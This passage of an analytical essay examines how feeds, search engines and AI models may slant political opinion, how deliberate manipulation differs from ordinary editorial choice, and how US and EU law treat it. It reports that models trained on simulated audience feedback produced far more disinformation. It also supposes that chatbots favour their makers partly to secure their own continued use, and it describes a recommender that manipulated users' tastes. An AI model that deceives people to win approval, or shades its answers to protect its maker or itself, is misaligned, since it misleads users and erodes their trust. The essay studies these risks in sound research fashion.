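| Social media posts | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

The models became more deceptive even though they were instructed to stay truthful. The increases are measured against the models before this training, so the 188.6% means that disinformation nearly tripled, not that most posts contained it. The simulated audience may have been easier to fool than real people, who can look up a claim or hear a rival's reply. But a real campaign that tested AI-written messages on voters and trained its model on the most successful ones would create much the same pressure to deceive.

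The election experiment is the closest of these cases to an AI system changing political opinion through its own pursuit of a goal. Even there, the model did not favor either candidate. It wrote for whichever one it was given, and training rewarded it for winning votes for either.

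## How to tell deliberate influence from ordinary editorial choice

Every ranking favours something. An editor who puts hospital waiting lists on the front page and immigration on page nine affects what readers worry about that day, but the choice is open and lawful. An engineer who sets a feed to favour recent posts makes a similar choice. A measured slant therefore shows only that a system favours some things over others. Showing that the influence is deliberate requires evidence that a person or a system was aiming at it.

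### Two accounts of manipulation

In the best-known definition, from *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), online manipulation means intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying. Rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, which removes options, are both done openly. Someone can manipulate people by lying, but also with true statements, for instance by framing them misleadingly or pointing out that everyone else agrees. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user can't see.

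An ordinary front page doesn't count as manipulation under this definition, because readers know that editors choose the stories. But if the newspaper's owner orders the editor to drop a story about another of the owner's companies, that is arguably manipulation, even though every printed word is accurate and the order is probably legal. Readers trust the front page to carry the day's most important news, and they can't easily notice that a story is missing.

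A feed tuned for engagement is harder to classify. Most users know that software picks their posts, but few could work out why they are seeing a particular one. Susser and colleagues add that people stop noticing a tool once they are used to it. So the influence is largely hidden, but it may not be intentional, because the company wanted people to keep scrolling. If angry posts hold their attention and their politics shift as a result, the company didn't intend that shift. The definition might cover the extra time they spend on the app, but not the change in their opinions.

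*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll and colleagues, 2023) avoids some of this difficulty by looking at how the system behaves. It discusses four possible ingredients of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to manipulate if its training rewards it for changing people. According to a passage from the paper quoted in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a system has intent if observers can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't require a humanlike mind.

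| Ingredient | Newspaper front page | Feed tuned for engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Sales, and sometimes the owner's politics | Exists whenever changing users would raise engagement |
| Intent | Editors can explain what they were trying to do | Likelier in a system that plans many posts ahead than in one that predicts the next click |
| Covertness | Usually low, since everyone gets the same page | Usually high, since each person gets a different feed |
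| Harm | Readers disagree about what would count | The same disagreement, and each user's share may be too small to notice |

The simulated news recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained would probably count as having intent, because it gave up early clicks to get more later, which looks like planning from the outside. In an earlier simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a short-horizon system pushed users' tastes in the same direction, though less strongly, without planning ahead. Two feeds could therefore affect their users similarly even if only one was manipulating them.

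Some philosophers object to making covertness a requirement for manipulation. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* calls the requirement too strict, because clear cases of manipulation are often open. The experiments on search results give this some support. A banner naming the favoured candidate reduced the effect of slanted results by less than half, so the results still swayed readers who could see the slant. Susser and colleagues would reply that open pressure is a different wrong. They also allow that manipulation may come in degrees. This view seems more useful for feeds, because users usually understand part of what a feed is doing.

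Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation always damages people's autonomy, even when it leads them to eat better or work harder. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock reply that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether a given technology reduces autonomy. On that view, finding a hidden slant in a feed doesn't show that its users have lost control of their opinions.

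### Six signs of intent

Outsiders can rarely see what an owner intended, so they have to infer it from signs. Each sign has at least one innocent explanation.

| Sign | What it can establish | Innocent explanation to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment of matched items | The system responds to the feature that differs, such as a party's name | Users click more on one version, and the system has learned from them |
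| A sudden change timed to an event | Something changed around that date | The event itself changed what people posted and read, or a routine update happened to fall then |
| Departure from stated policy | The company's public description is wrong | A bug, an outdated web page or an employee acting alone |
| Concealment | Somebody wanted to keep the practice from users | Trade secrecy, or fear that spammers would exploit the details |
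| Benefit to the owner | A motive | Coincidence, or content that is popular anyway |
| Internal records or code | Who ordered what, and when | Code that never ran or had another purpose |

Comparing matched items is usually the best test outsiders can run. A researcher could publish two new pages that are identical except for the candidate's name and compare how a search engine ranks them. New pages have no history of clicks, so an immediate gap in ranking can't come from how users reacted to them, but it could come from what the system learned from older pages about the same candidates. A gap would therefore show that the name affects the ranking, but not that anyone intended it to.

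Timing is weaker evidence of deliberate influence than it looks, because political events are so frequent. Suppose a researcher treats any jump in the data as suspicious if it falls within three days of a major political event. With 20 such events a year, spread out so that the periods don't overlap, the suspicious periods cover 140 of the 365 days. About 38% of jumps at random dates would then look suspicious. Researchers can avoid this by naming the date before they look at the data. Even then, the events of that day could have drawn readers by themselves, a problem Graham and Andrejevic faced with Musk's posts. Comparing the data with data from a country where the platform had not yet introduced a suspected update would help more.

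A company's policy has to be specific before anyone can tell whether the company has departed from it. OpenAI's published rules for its models, as Finke and Casper quote them, forbid steering users through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". An auditor can test a model against that rule much more easily than against xAI's promise of a "maximally truth-seeking" system. Even a good policy doesn't guarantee that a model will behave well, though. Finke and Casper found nothing from Google or Alibaba about how their models should handle conflicts of interest, and detected no favouritism in either company's models. xAI often talks about neutrality, but its models showed the most favouritism.

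Concealment by itself is weak evidence of deliberate influence, because nearly every company conceals how its ranking works. The law professor Sonia Katyal points out in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that many algorithms are proprietary and therefore hard for outsiders to examine. Selective concealment is stronger evidence, and a false denial would be stronger still. For example, if a platform published all its ranking rules except the one that promoted its owner's posts, fear of spammers would be a poor explanation for the omission.

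Some signs of intent are much stronger evidence than others, as these made-up numbers show. Suppose 95% of deliberate slants benefit the owner, and so do 50% of accidental ones. Finding a benefit then multiplies the odds of intent by 1.9, which would raise a 10% probability of intent to only about 17%. Now suppose investigators would find a written instruction in half of deliberate cases and in one accidental case out of 200, perhaps because they misread a test file. Finding an instruction then multiplies the odds by 100, which would raise the same 10% to about 92%.

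Even internal records may not show whether a slant was deliberate. The code that Twitter published included labels for Musk, Democrats and Republicans, but readers couldn't tell from the code whether the labels were only for statistics, as the company said. A slant can also be missing from the code entirely, because a trained system stores most of what it has learned as millions or billions of numbers that no engineer wrote. In that case, the most useful records are probably test results and emails from before the launch, which could show that staff had measured the slant and released the system anyway.

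### A model that is gentle about its maker

The favouritism that Finke and Casper measured is a good case for trying to tell deliberate influence from ordinary editorial choice, because their equation had already ruled out several innocent explanations. The results also barely changed when they accounted for stories too recent for a model to know about, and the AI models that graded the answers showed no favouritism of their own.

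The slant is easy to mistake for good judgement. A DeepSeek model was asked whether OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. It replied that the allegation was unproven, came from a competitor and didn't justify "competitive panic", which a fair-minded lawyer might also have said. Finke and Casper offer three explanations for why models from four companies show this slant, and more than one could be true.

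When an AI model favours its maker in discussing the news, the company may have intended it. The document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave has been cited as possible evidence of such intent, because it tells Claude to be quite cautious about causing Anthropic reputational, legal, political or financial harm. That evidence seems thin. The passage is about harm from Claude's own actions, such as helping with something illegal, and doesn't tell Claude how to discuss bad news about Anthropic. The document also says that Anthropic doesn't want Claude to privilege the company's interests when deciding how to help users. A model might still wrongly apply the instruction about harm to news about Anthropic, but then the company would not have intended the favouritism.

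A model could also come to favor its developer by accident if it is trained partly on text by the company's own employees, who probably think better of the company than most people do. OpenAI asks its models to consider the company's "broader goals of benefiting humanity" when they interpret the rest of its rules, and a model could treat that as a reason to protect OpenAI's reputation.

The remaining possibility is that the aim emerged in training, though none of the company's choices pointed towards it. Most chatbots receive instructions that name their maker. A model might infer that its maker's good reputation helps keep it in use or serves its other aims, and defend the company for that reason. This explanation needs the most assumptions, and nothing in the experiment specifically supports it. It would also be the most worrying, because the company couldn't fix the problem by deleting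 a line of instructions or a batch of documents.

The experiment can't separate these explanations, but other tests could help.

| Test | If the company intended it | If it was an accident of the company's choices | If the aim emerged in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the training records | Instructions or scoring that reward kind answers about the company | One-sided text or loosely worded rules, with no such purpose | Neither |
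| Retrain a copy without the company's own documents | Slant remains if other training rewards it | Slant shrinks if the documents caused it | Slant probably remains |
| Tell the model that a rival made it | Depends on what the company taught it | Slant probably stays with the real maker | Slant probably moves to the rival |
| Vary whether the story threatens the model's own future | Probably little change | Probably little change | Slant may grow with the threat |

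Outsiders can run the last two tests themselves. For example, researchers could tell Grok that Anthropic made it. If its favouritism stayed with stories about xAI, Grok would seem to have learned to favour that particular company, though it might also have rejected the researchers' claim. If the favouritism moved to stories about Anthropic, Grok would seem to be defending whichever company it identified as its maker. That wouldn't prove that the aim had emerged by itself, because xAI could have trained Grok to defend its maker in general.

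For some models, outsiders can also find out when the slant appeared. If a company publishes versions from before and after post-training, researchers can test both on the same stories. A slant that appears only in the later version would suggest that it came from the company's rules and scoring rather than from the web text used in earlier training. The training records would reveal more than any of these tests, but only the companies have them. Finke and Casper ask companies to report how they shape their models' attitudes towards the companies themselves.

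They also suggest a partial remedy that works whatever the cause of the slant. Developers could train a model to mention its conflict of interest when it discusses its maker, as Claude already did in a small fraction of its answers. The slant would remain, but readers would know to allow for it.

### What American law protects

In the United States, proof that a platform shaped its feed deliberately can help the company in court. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that limited how large platforms could remove, label or push down users' posts, and Texas banned doing so based on a post's viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, which had not examined everything the laws covered. But a majority also said that Facebook and YouTube are expressing themselves when they apply their content rules to their main feeds, much as a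 newspaper does when it chooses articles. A state can't override those choices to get a balance of views it prefers.

The majority relied on a 1974 case about a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply to newspapers that criticised them. The Court had some sympathy with the fear that a few media empires could manipulate public opinion, but it struck down the law because it thought government control of editors was worse. It held that the First Amendment protects editorial judgement "whether fair or unfair". An owner who openly sets a feed to favour one party would therefore have a strong defence.

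The Court left open what happens when no person makes the judgement. In a footnote, the majority said it was not addressing feeds that respond only to how users behave, without applying any content standards of their own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in a separate opinion that if people decide to remove posts promoting a candidate and write an algorithm to do it, the Constitution protects their choice. She was less sure about an owner who tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide what is hateful. Foreign control of a platform might also affect whether the Constitution protects its choices.

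Lower courts have begun to fill the gap in cases about a California law that restricts personalised feeds for children. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that an algorithm is more likely to count as expression the more it carries out human editors' directions, and that one that only gives users what they appear to want probably doesn't count. In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila applied this reasoning to Meta, TikTok and YouTube in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The companies had argued that their feeds express a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting, and that staff had made an expressive choice by telling the software to maximise engagement. Davila was not persuaded. He described the feeds as a mirror of users' perceived interests and refused to suspend the restrictions on personalised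 feeds while the cases continued.

If other courts follow this reasoning, an accidental political slant in an engagement-driven feed could be easier to regulate than a deliberate one. A platform will also find it harder to argue in court that its feed expresses a political viewpoint if it has told users that it has none.

Regulators have other options. The Supreme Court noted that governments can use competition law to protect people's access to many sources. These rulings also don't allow a company to lie about its ranking. A platform that promised neutrality and secretly broke that promise could face a claim for deceiving its customers. The claim would be about the false promise, regardless of which side the ranking favored.

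### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. Article 5 covers techniques that work below people's awareness and those that are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

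The ban mentions both purpose and effect, and its preamble adds that a company need not have intended the harm. "Purposefully" is still an odd word to apply to software. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, which discussed the draft wording, proposed using Carroll and colleagues' idea of intent to separate a systematic pattern from manipulation by chance. The significant-harm condition may be a larger obstacle to applying the ban to political influence. A feed that moved a million people slightly to the right probably would not count as significantly harming any one of them, although the Act also covers harm to groups.

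The Digital Services Act can address a feed's effects without proof that anyone intended them. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks every year, including effects on public debate and elections. These companies must also pay for an independent audit, explain the main factors in their recommendations and offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

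These duties are broad, but the law doesn't define a baseline for a politically balanced feed. A platform writes its own risk assessment and can choose a flattering comparison. The rules on data access may be more useful for detecting a slant. Since 29 October 2025, researchers approved by national regulators have been able to request internal data from these platforms to study such risks. They could use records of how often a platform showed particular posts, and of when the ranking changed, to test many of the innocent explanations that outside audits can't. Platforms can ask regulators to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets, and the rules don't let researchers search executives' emails.

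A third European law, the Digital Markets Act, sets a clear test for one kind of favouritism. The largest "gatekeeper" companies may not rank their own products and services above similar ones from other firms (quoted in Finke and Casper), and nobody has to prove a motive. State Senator Scott Wiener proposed a similar law in California in March 2026. Such a rule works because a regulator can compare two shopping services fairly easily, but it wouldn't stop a search engine from favouring articles that praised its owner.

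### Whether intent should matter

Many people who study these systems think the search for intent is a distraction. Katyal argues that designers' innocent omissions can reproduce old prejudices, and that an algorithm's mistake can ruin someone who loses a job or a loan because of it. Victims may not know they have a complaint. Katyal quotes a lawyer for women who never saw certain job advertisements on Facebook: "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing." Katyal's remedies include codes of conduct, published assessments of a system's likely effects and legal protection for whistleblowers, none of which requires proof that anybody meant harm.

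*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* supports part of this view. Designers remain responsible for manipulation they didn't intend, because otherwise companies could escape blame by never checking what their systems had learned. Financial law shows that legislators can choose whether to require intent, since market manipulation requires it in the United States but not in Britain. The difference hardly matters to readers, because a vote changed by a badly chosen training signal counts the same as one changed by a secret order.

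The objection to a rule based on effects alone is that every ranking has effects, so the rule would have no natural limit. Someone, probably a government official, would have to decide how much coverage each party deserves. Chronological feeds wouldn't solve this, since they favour whoever posts most often. The Supreme Court's warning about officials who correct the balance of debate is somewhat persuasive here, even for readers who would like the correction.

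Intent also helps predict whether a slant will return. A company can usually remove an accidental slant without losing anything it wanted. But an owner who ordered the slant has a reason to bring it back in a form that auditors won't recognise, for instance by boosting their own posts too slightly for anyone to notice. Investigators who treated the two cases alike would stop watching for deliberate slant too early.

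It seems reasonable to require a company to investigate, publish its findings and fix the problem when the effects warrant it, and to punish only those who intended the influence or knew about it and did nothing. Audits matter more under this rule, because a company that has read one can no longer claim it didn't know. xAI, for example, can now read how much more lenient its models were about xAI than other companies' models were. If a later version of Grok shows the same gap on new stories, it will be much harder for xAI to call the gap an accident.
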